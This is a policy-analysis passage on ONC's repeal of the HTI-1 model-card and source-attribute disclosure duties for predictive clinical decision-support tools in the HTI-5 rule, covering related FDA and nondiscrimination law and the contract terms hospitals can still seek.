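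Local testing matters most for models without disclosures, because hospitals have little else to judge them by. Nong and colleagues found that 61% of model-using hospitals had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. ONC's 2024 figures are higher, at roughly 80% for accuracy and 75% for bias. Some of the increase may be real, but some may come from differences in how the two reports count hospitals that tested only some of their models.

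Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. This makes the exemption for in-house models look less worrying, since the hospitals using it tended to have the staff to check their work. Outside models that poorer, independent hospitals buy and connect themselves are a bigger concern, because those hospitals got no federal disclosure and were less likely to do their own testing.

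### What other federal law reaches

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, whoever makes it. Some tools outside HTI-1 therefore face stricter regulation than those it covers. A company selling software that looks for tumours in scans generally needs FDA authorisation before marketing it, and the FDA examines evidence on safety and effectiveness that ONC never asked for. ONC declined to exempt such devices from HTI-1, reasoning that their makers would already have most of the required information.

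The Cures Act takes some decision support out of the FDA's hands. Software escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional;
- the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations and does not have to rely primarily on the software.

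In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions with a more permissive version. Among other changes, the FDA said it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The FDA still considers software that raises an urgent sepsis alarm to be a device, because a doctor has little time to review its reasoning. It is much less likely to scrutinize a readmission score that a discharge planner can consult without time pressure. The agency has also rarely treated hospitals that write software for their own patients as device manufacturers.

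In October 2026, groups representing hospitals and doctors urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This would help with a generative tool from a company outside the certification programme, but only if the tool is a medical device, and software that only drafts notes usually isn't one.

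The nondiscrimination rule at 45 CFR 92.210 binds the hospital rather than the software developer. It applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, which includes almost every hospital, and covers any tool they use to support clinical decisions, including tools they built themselves. Since 1 May 2025 they have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi set aside the wider rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, but it did not strike down the duty on decision-support tools as a whole.

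This duty is narrower than HTI-1's. A sepsis score that performs equally badly for all patients does not breach it. The duty also gives the hospital no right to information from the tool's developer. The hospital could look up whether race was an input to a model covered by HTI-1, but for a model it had connected itself, it had to ask the developer, with no guarantee of an answer. HHS said it would consider whether the developer had given the hospital such information, so a hospital may have had a partial excuse if the developer refused to answer.

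A model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments may receive no close examination under either the device statute or section 92.210. Clinics use these predictions to decide which slots to double-book. The device statute excludes software for administrative support, including appointment schedules, and HHS has said that section 92.210 does not cover patient scheduling. A clinic whose scheduling discriminates can still violate the general ban on discrimination, but it has no specific duty to check for discrimination in advance.

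*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) found that scheduling based on predictions of missed appointments could make Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. The model rated them as more likely to miss appointments, so the system put them in double-booked slots more often. ONC cited this research when it refused to exempt administrative tools from the definition of a Predictive DSI. If the clinic's record vendor supplied the model, HTI-1 required the vendor to disclose whether race was an input and how it had tried to reduce bias. If the clinic bought the model elsewhere, none of the three rules required anyone to disclose this information.

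### Was the boundary fair?

Certified developers could reasonably complain that they had to document their models, manage the risks and keep the information current, while HTI-1 required none of this of a competitor selling a similar model directly to the same hospital. The rule also gave record vendors a reason to leave a promising outside model out of their product and let each customer connect it, which avoided these duties. Hospitals would then have had less information about the model than if the vendor had bundled it.

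The main argument for the boundary is that record vendors were the most common source of predictive models. Their tools also have a commercial advantage because they come with software the hospital already owns and take little extra work to install. A hospital without data scientists may switch one on just because it is available. If an agency can reach only some suppliers, it is sensible to start with those whose products hospitals adopt with the least deliberation.

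The duties depended on whether a supplier had a certified product, not on its size. A small company with one certified product and one modest model had the full set of duties, while a large technology company with no certified product had none. When ONC repealed the duties, it said that the changes in HTI-5 as a whole would lower barriers to entry and increase competition in the market for certified health IT. That is plausible for small certified developers, since documenting a model costs nearly as much for a developer with few customers as for one with many. An exemption for small developers, or for models in use at only a few hospitals, would have dealt with that problem while keeping the disclosures for the products that most hospitals use.

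The complaint about uncertified competitors was harder to fix because ONC could not impose the duties on a company that had never sought a certificate. It could have made the burden more equal by removing the duties from certified developers, as it eventually did, or by making them responsible for everyone else's models, which it had tried in 2023 and found unworkable. On balance, the unequal rule seems better for hospitals than no rule, because it gave them information about the models they were most likely to have, and a certified developer could avoid most of the extra work by not supplying predictive models.

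## Were the disclosures used, and why did ONC repeal them?

By October 2026, ONC had concluded that clinicians rarely opened HTI-1's model cards while treating patients, according to Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the repeal, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some commenters had told ONC that the cards were mainly for the staff who buy, approve and monitor a hospital's software, rather than for clinicians.

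It is hard to say how much either group used the cards. Nonalgorithmic relays ONC's conclusion without view counts or survey results. The commenters replied by explaining who the cards were for, but they didn't show that those people relied on them.

### Evidence of use

Outsiders cannot easily measure how much the disclosures were used, because the source attributes appear only inside hospitals' software, to users the hospital selects. A researcher would need many hospitals to cooperate to count how many entries were complete or how often staff opened them. The national surveys of hospitals' predictive models covered 2023 and 2024, before the duties began. Drummond's August 2024 survey was also too early, and it asked developers how hard they found compliance.

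ONC had little time to learn from experience. The duties began on 1 January 2025, and ONC published its proposal to remove them on 29 December 2025. By then, a hospital that reviewed its models once a year would have had one chance to use the source attributes.

Some of the low use at the bedside was also to be expected, because HTI-1 let hospitals withhold the attributes from most of their doctors and nurses.

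Suppose a sepsis score runs on 20,000 patients a year. Before approving it, six members of a hospital's AI committee each read its source attributes once, learn that the training data left out pregnant women, and switch the score off on the maternity ward. A log would show only six openings for 20,000 patients, even though those readings changed the care of every patient on that ward.

The committee might also have learned very little if the developer had marked external validation and other key entries "not available". A useful study would therefore have to count such entries across many products and ask committees whether the completed entries had ever changed a decision.

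### From the proposal to the final rule

ONC proposed the repeal as part of a much larger cut, which would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's fact sheet. Comments closed on 27 February 2026. ONC released the final rule on 26 October (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*) and published it two days later at 91 FR 67916.

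| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria removed | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left unchanged | 19 | 39 |
| The 13 privacy and security criteria | Remove | Keep |
| Source attributes and risk management for predictive tools | Remove | Remove |

ONC kept 20 of the criteria it had proposed to remove, including the 13 privacy and security criteria. Most commenters had opposed removing those 13, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article that welcomed the final rule. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they had the least power to get security features written into their contracts.

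According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of comments also opposed removing the model cards, but ONC removed them anyway. The balance of comments therefore doesn't explain why ONC kept one set of requirements and dropped the other.

Gayed argues that ONC kept federal requirements where buyers cannot easily check a product themselves, and let the market decide how vendors explain their AI. But training data is at least as hard to check as security. A hospital can hire a firm to test a product for security weaknesses, while only the developer knows which patients its training data left out.

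A more likely explanation is that ONC wanted a narrower programme. The head of ONC, Tom Keane, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". ONC says in the preamble to the final rule that it will focus future certification on interfaces that use FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. Model cards, unlike privacy and security, do not matter directly to data exchange.

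Three of HTI-5's amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, slightly later than the rest, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from its audit office, GAO. Congress could still overturn the rule by joint resolution if the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto.

### What is left of the DSI criterion

The DSI criterion remains in a reduced form. Pennic reports that HTI-5 removes paragraphs (iv), (v) and (vi) of the criterion, along with the duty in 45 CFR 170.402(b)(4) to keep the source attributes and risk management up to date.

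| Paragraph of 170.315(b)(11) | What it requires | From 28 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | Alerts and other interventions appear while the user is working in the software | Stays |
| (ii) | Hospital staff can configure interventions by role, and users can give feedback on evidence-based alerts | Stays |
| (iii) | Selected staff can activate evidence-based and predictive DSIs | Stays |
| (iv) | The lists of source attributes | Goes |
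| (v) | Selected users can read, edit and add to the source attributes | Goes |
| (vi) | The developer manages risk and publishes a summary | Goes |

Pennic discusses only predictive tools, but deleting paragraph (iv) in full would also remove the shorter list of 13 attributes for evidence-based alerts. Certified software will still have to let a hospital switch on a sepsis score, but it will not need a screen where staff can read how the developer built the score or record their own test results.

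The reduced criterion very probably remains in the Base EHR definition, because the statute still calls for these records to support clinical decisions and no other criterion now covers this. If so, hospitals will still need it to avoid the Medicare penalty, but the certificate will no longer entitle them to any facts about their algorithms.

Developers have already built the disclosure screens, and some may leave them in place, which could be worse than removing them. A company that retrains its sepsis score in 2027 will have no certification duty to replace the old test results, and a doctor who remembers the federal requirement may assume those results are current.

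### Little use at the point of care

ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the repeal, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. That does not show that the cards had no utility, particularly after less than a year. But ONC could fairly answer that a federal mandate needs some evidence in its favour, and that the mandate's supporters had not supplied much.

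The commenters replied that the real readers were governance, procurement and safety teams. Nonalgorithmic adds that the card gave a hospital's committee a record it could later use to compare what the vendor had promised with what the tool did. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value but did not change its decision.

The reply is a good argument against full repeal, but it also points to a weakness in HTI-1. A committee that meets once a month does not need to view the information through the patient record system. The developer could send it a document, which would cost less than building and maintaining screens. ONC could have kept the 31 attributes, dropped the software functions and required developers to publish their answers. Clinicians would have lost little, and researchers and small hospitals could have compared products for the first time.

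### The cost of compliance

HHS estimates the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion, the present value of saving $108.1 million a year in perpetuity from 2027, discounted at 7% a year. The estimate covers the whole rule, which removes or revises 21 criteria and cuts back duties such as real-world testing.

The headline savings figure of $108.1 million a year covers everything in the final rule and does not separate out the DSI changes, so it is only an upper limit on what those changes save. In slides on the proposal, ONC estimated that developers would save 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, or about 4,000 hours each, which implies roughly 350 developers. Divided evenly among them, the $108.1 million comes to about $309,000 a year per developer.

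The average cost could be misleading because the DSI costs were concentrated. According to Gayed, ONC said that the requirements affected a relatively limited group of developers and that it had not seen benefits to justify the cost. A company with dozens of predictive tools may have spent well above the average. But a small group of developers also means a smaller total cost, and this group supplied models to most of the hospitals that used predictive AI, so a few companies' disclosures could have informed many hospitals.

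Repeal saves developers the cost of updating entries, analysing risks and documenting new tools, but it cannot recover what they spent building the screens before January 2025. The savings may be substantial because companies now revise AI models so often, although frequent revisions also make current information more valuable to hospitals.

ONC also argued that the burden discouraged investment, according to Nonalgorithmic. If developers held back useful tools to avoid documenting them, patients may have lost more than the compliance figures indicate. A drop in new tools from certified developers after 2025, compared with companies outside the programme, would be evidence of this. Without such a comparison, the concern is reasonable but a weak basis for repeal.

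### Other regulators' responsibility

ONC's remaining argument was that the FDA is responsible for the safety of algorithms, and that the federal nondiscrimination rule covers discrimination. This division makes sense for tools that the FDA reviews as medical devices. But many predictive tools are not regulated as devices, and the nondiscrimination rule does not require them to be accurate.

The repeal also makes the nondiscrimination rule, which ONC is relying on, harder for hospitals to follow. Under HTI-1, a hospital could check the source attributes to see whether its record vendor's tools used race, sex or age as inputs. After 28 December it will have to ask the vendor, and the certification programme will not require the vendor to reply.

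Politics probably mattered too. According to Reed Smith, ONC also justified the proposal as consistent with the White House's deregulatory stance on AI. The final rule cites two executive orders from 2025, one on deregulation in general and one on regulations that reduce competition. Given those orders, ONC might well have removed the disclosures even if there had been better evidence that hospitals used them.

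### Developers, hospitals and clinicians

The EHR Association (2026), which represents record developers, said on the day of release that it was "pleased" ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. It was still evaluating the rule, and its statement does not mention decision support, so it is unclear how much its members cared about that part of the rule.

Hospitals and medical practices were more worried. Jill Hughes, a health technology reporter, wrote that the American Hospital Association (AHA), the health data exchange group WEDI, and MGMA, which represents medical practices, had expressed concern about the proposed DSI changes. MGMA argued that practices would have to assess vendors' AI tools on their own and take on inappropriate risk. AHA's view was consistent with its position when ONC issued HTI-1. At that time, AHA (2023) said it had supported another group's comments on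 the benefits of "reasonable algorithmic transparency".

These groups had an interest in the outcome because their members received the information while developers did the work. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a society of clinicians and researchers who work with health data, is a more telling critic because it had previously raised concerns about burden, telling ONC that developers would struggle with the timelines in earlier rules. In its comment letter on HTI-5, AMIA (2026) said that the proposed removals, including that of AI-specific certification, went beyond what it had suggested.

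### What a hospital can still get by contract

A hospital can ask for the same facts in its purchase agreement. Nonalgorithmic recommends making disclosure of the 31 attributes a contract term and requiring it again with every model update. Many health record vendors already have this information on file.

A contract can also go further than HTI-1 did. A hospital buying a sepsis score could require:

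- the date of every outside test and the version of the model tested;
- notice before the company retrains the model, with time to test the new version;
- accuracy results for the hospital's own patients; and
- a refund, or the right to leave early, if the company breaks these terms.

The first item would have exposed the sepsis company's outdated 2021 results. The last would give the hospital its own remedy, so it would not need to wait for a certification body or ONC to act. Contracts can also cover the outside tools that HTI-1 did not.

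Getting the vendor to agree is difficult. A hospital has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when the vendor could still lose the sale. But most hospitals already have a record system, and replacing it can take years. If the vendor adds a predictive tool to that system in a routine upgrade, there may be no new contract to negotiate. The hospital can refuse to turn the tool on, but it can't credibly threaten to change vendors over a missing description of training data.

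Large health systems are in the best position to negotiate for information about models. They bring vendors more revenue, and they tend to have lawyers who can draft the terms and data scientists who can tell whether an answer is adequate. Small and rural hospitals have less revenue to offer and fewer such staff, and they were already less likely to test models on their own patients. ONC heard the same argument about bargaining power when it decided to keep the privacy and security criteria. The argument applies similarly to model cards, because a small hospital that cannot negotiate for encryption probably cannot negotiate for validation results either.

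Smaller buyers may benefit when a developer writes a full set of answers for a large customer, because the developer can then send the same answers to everyone else with almost no extra work. Hospitals that buy through a purchasing group could jointly require the answers as a condition of purchase. But a developer might prefer to keep the document confidential, especially if the results are poor.

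Hospitals can also monitor the tools themselves, which requires staff but not the vendor's consent. Nonalgorithmic cites WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

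A hospital could keep a similar record for its sepsis score by counting the alarms doctors dismissed and the septic patients the score missed. This would show how well the score works on local patients, which matters more than its results elsewhere. But the record would not show which patients the training data left out, and the hospital would have to use the score on patients before learning anything. A small medical practice may see too few cases of any one condition to learn much even then.
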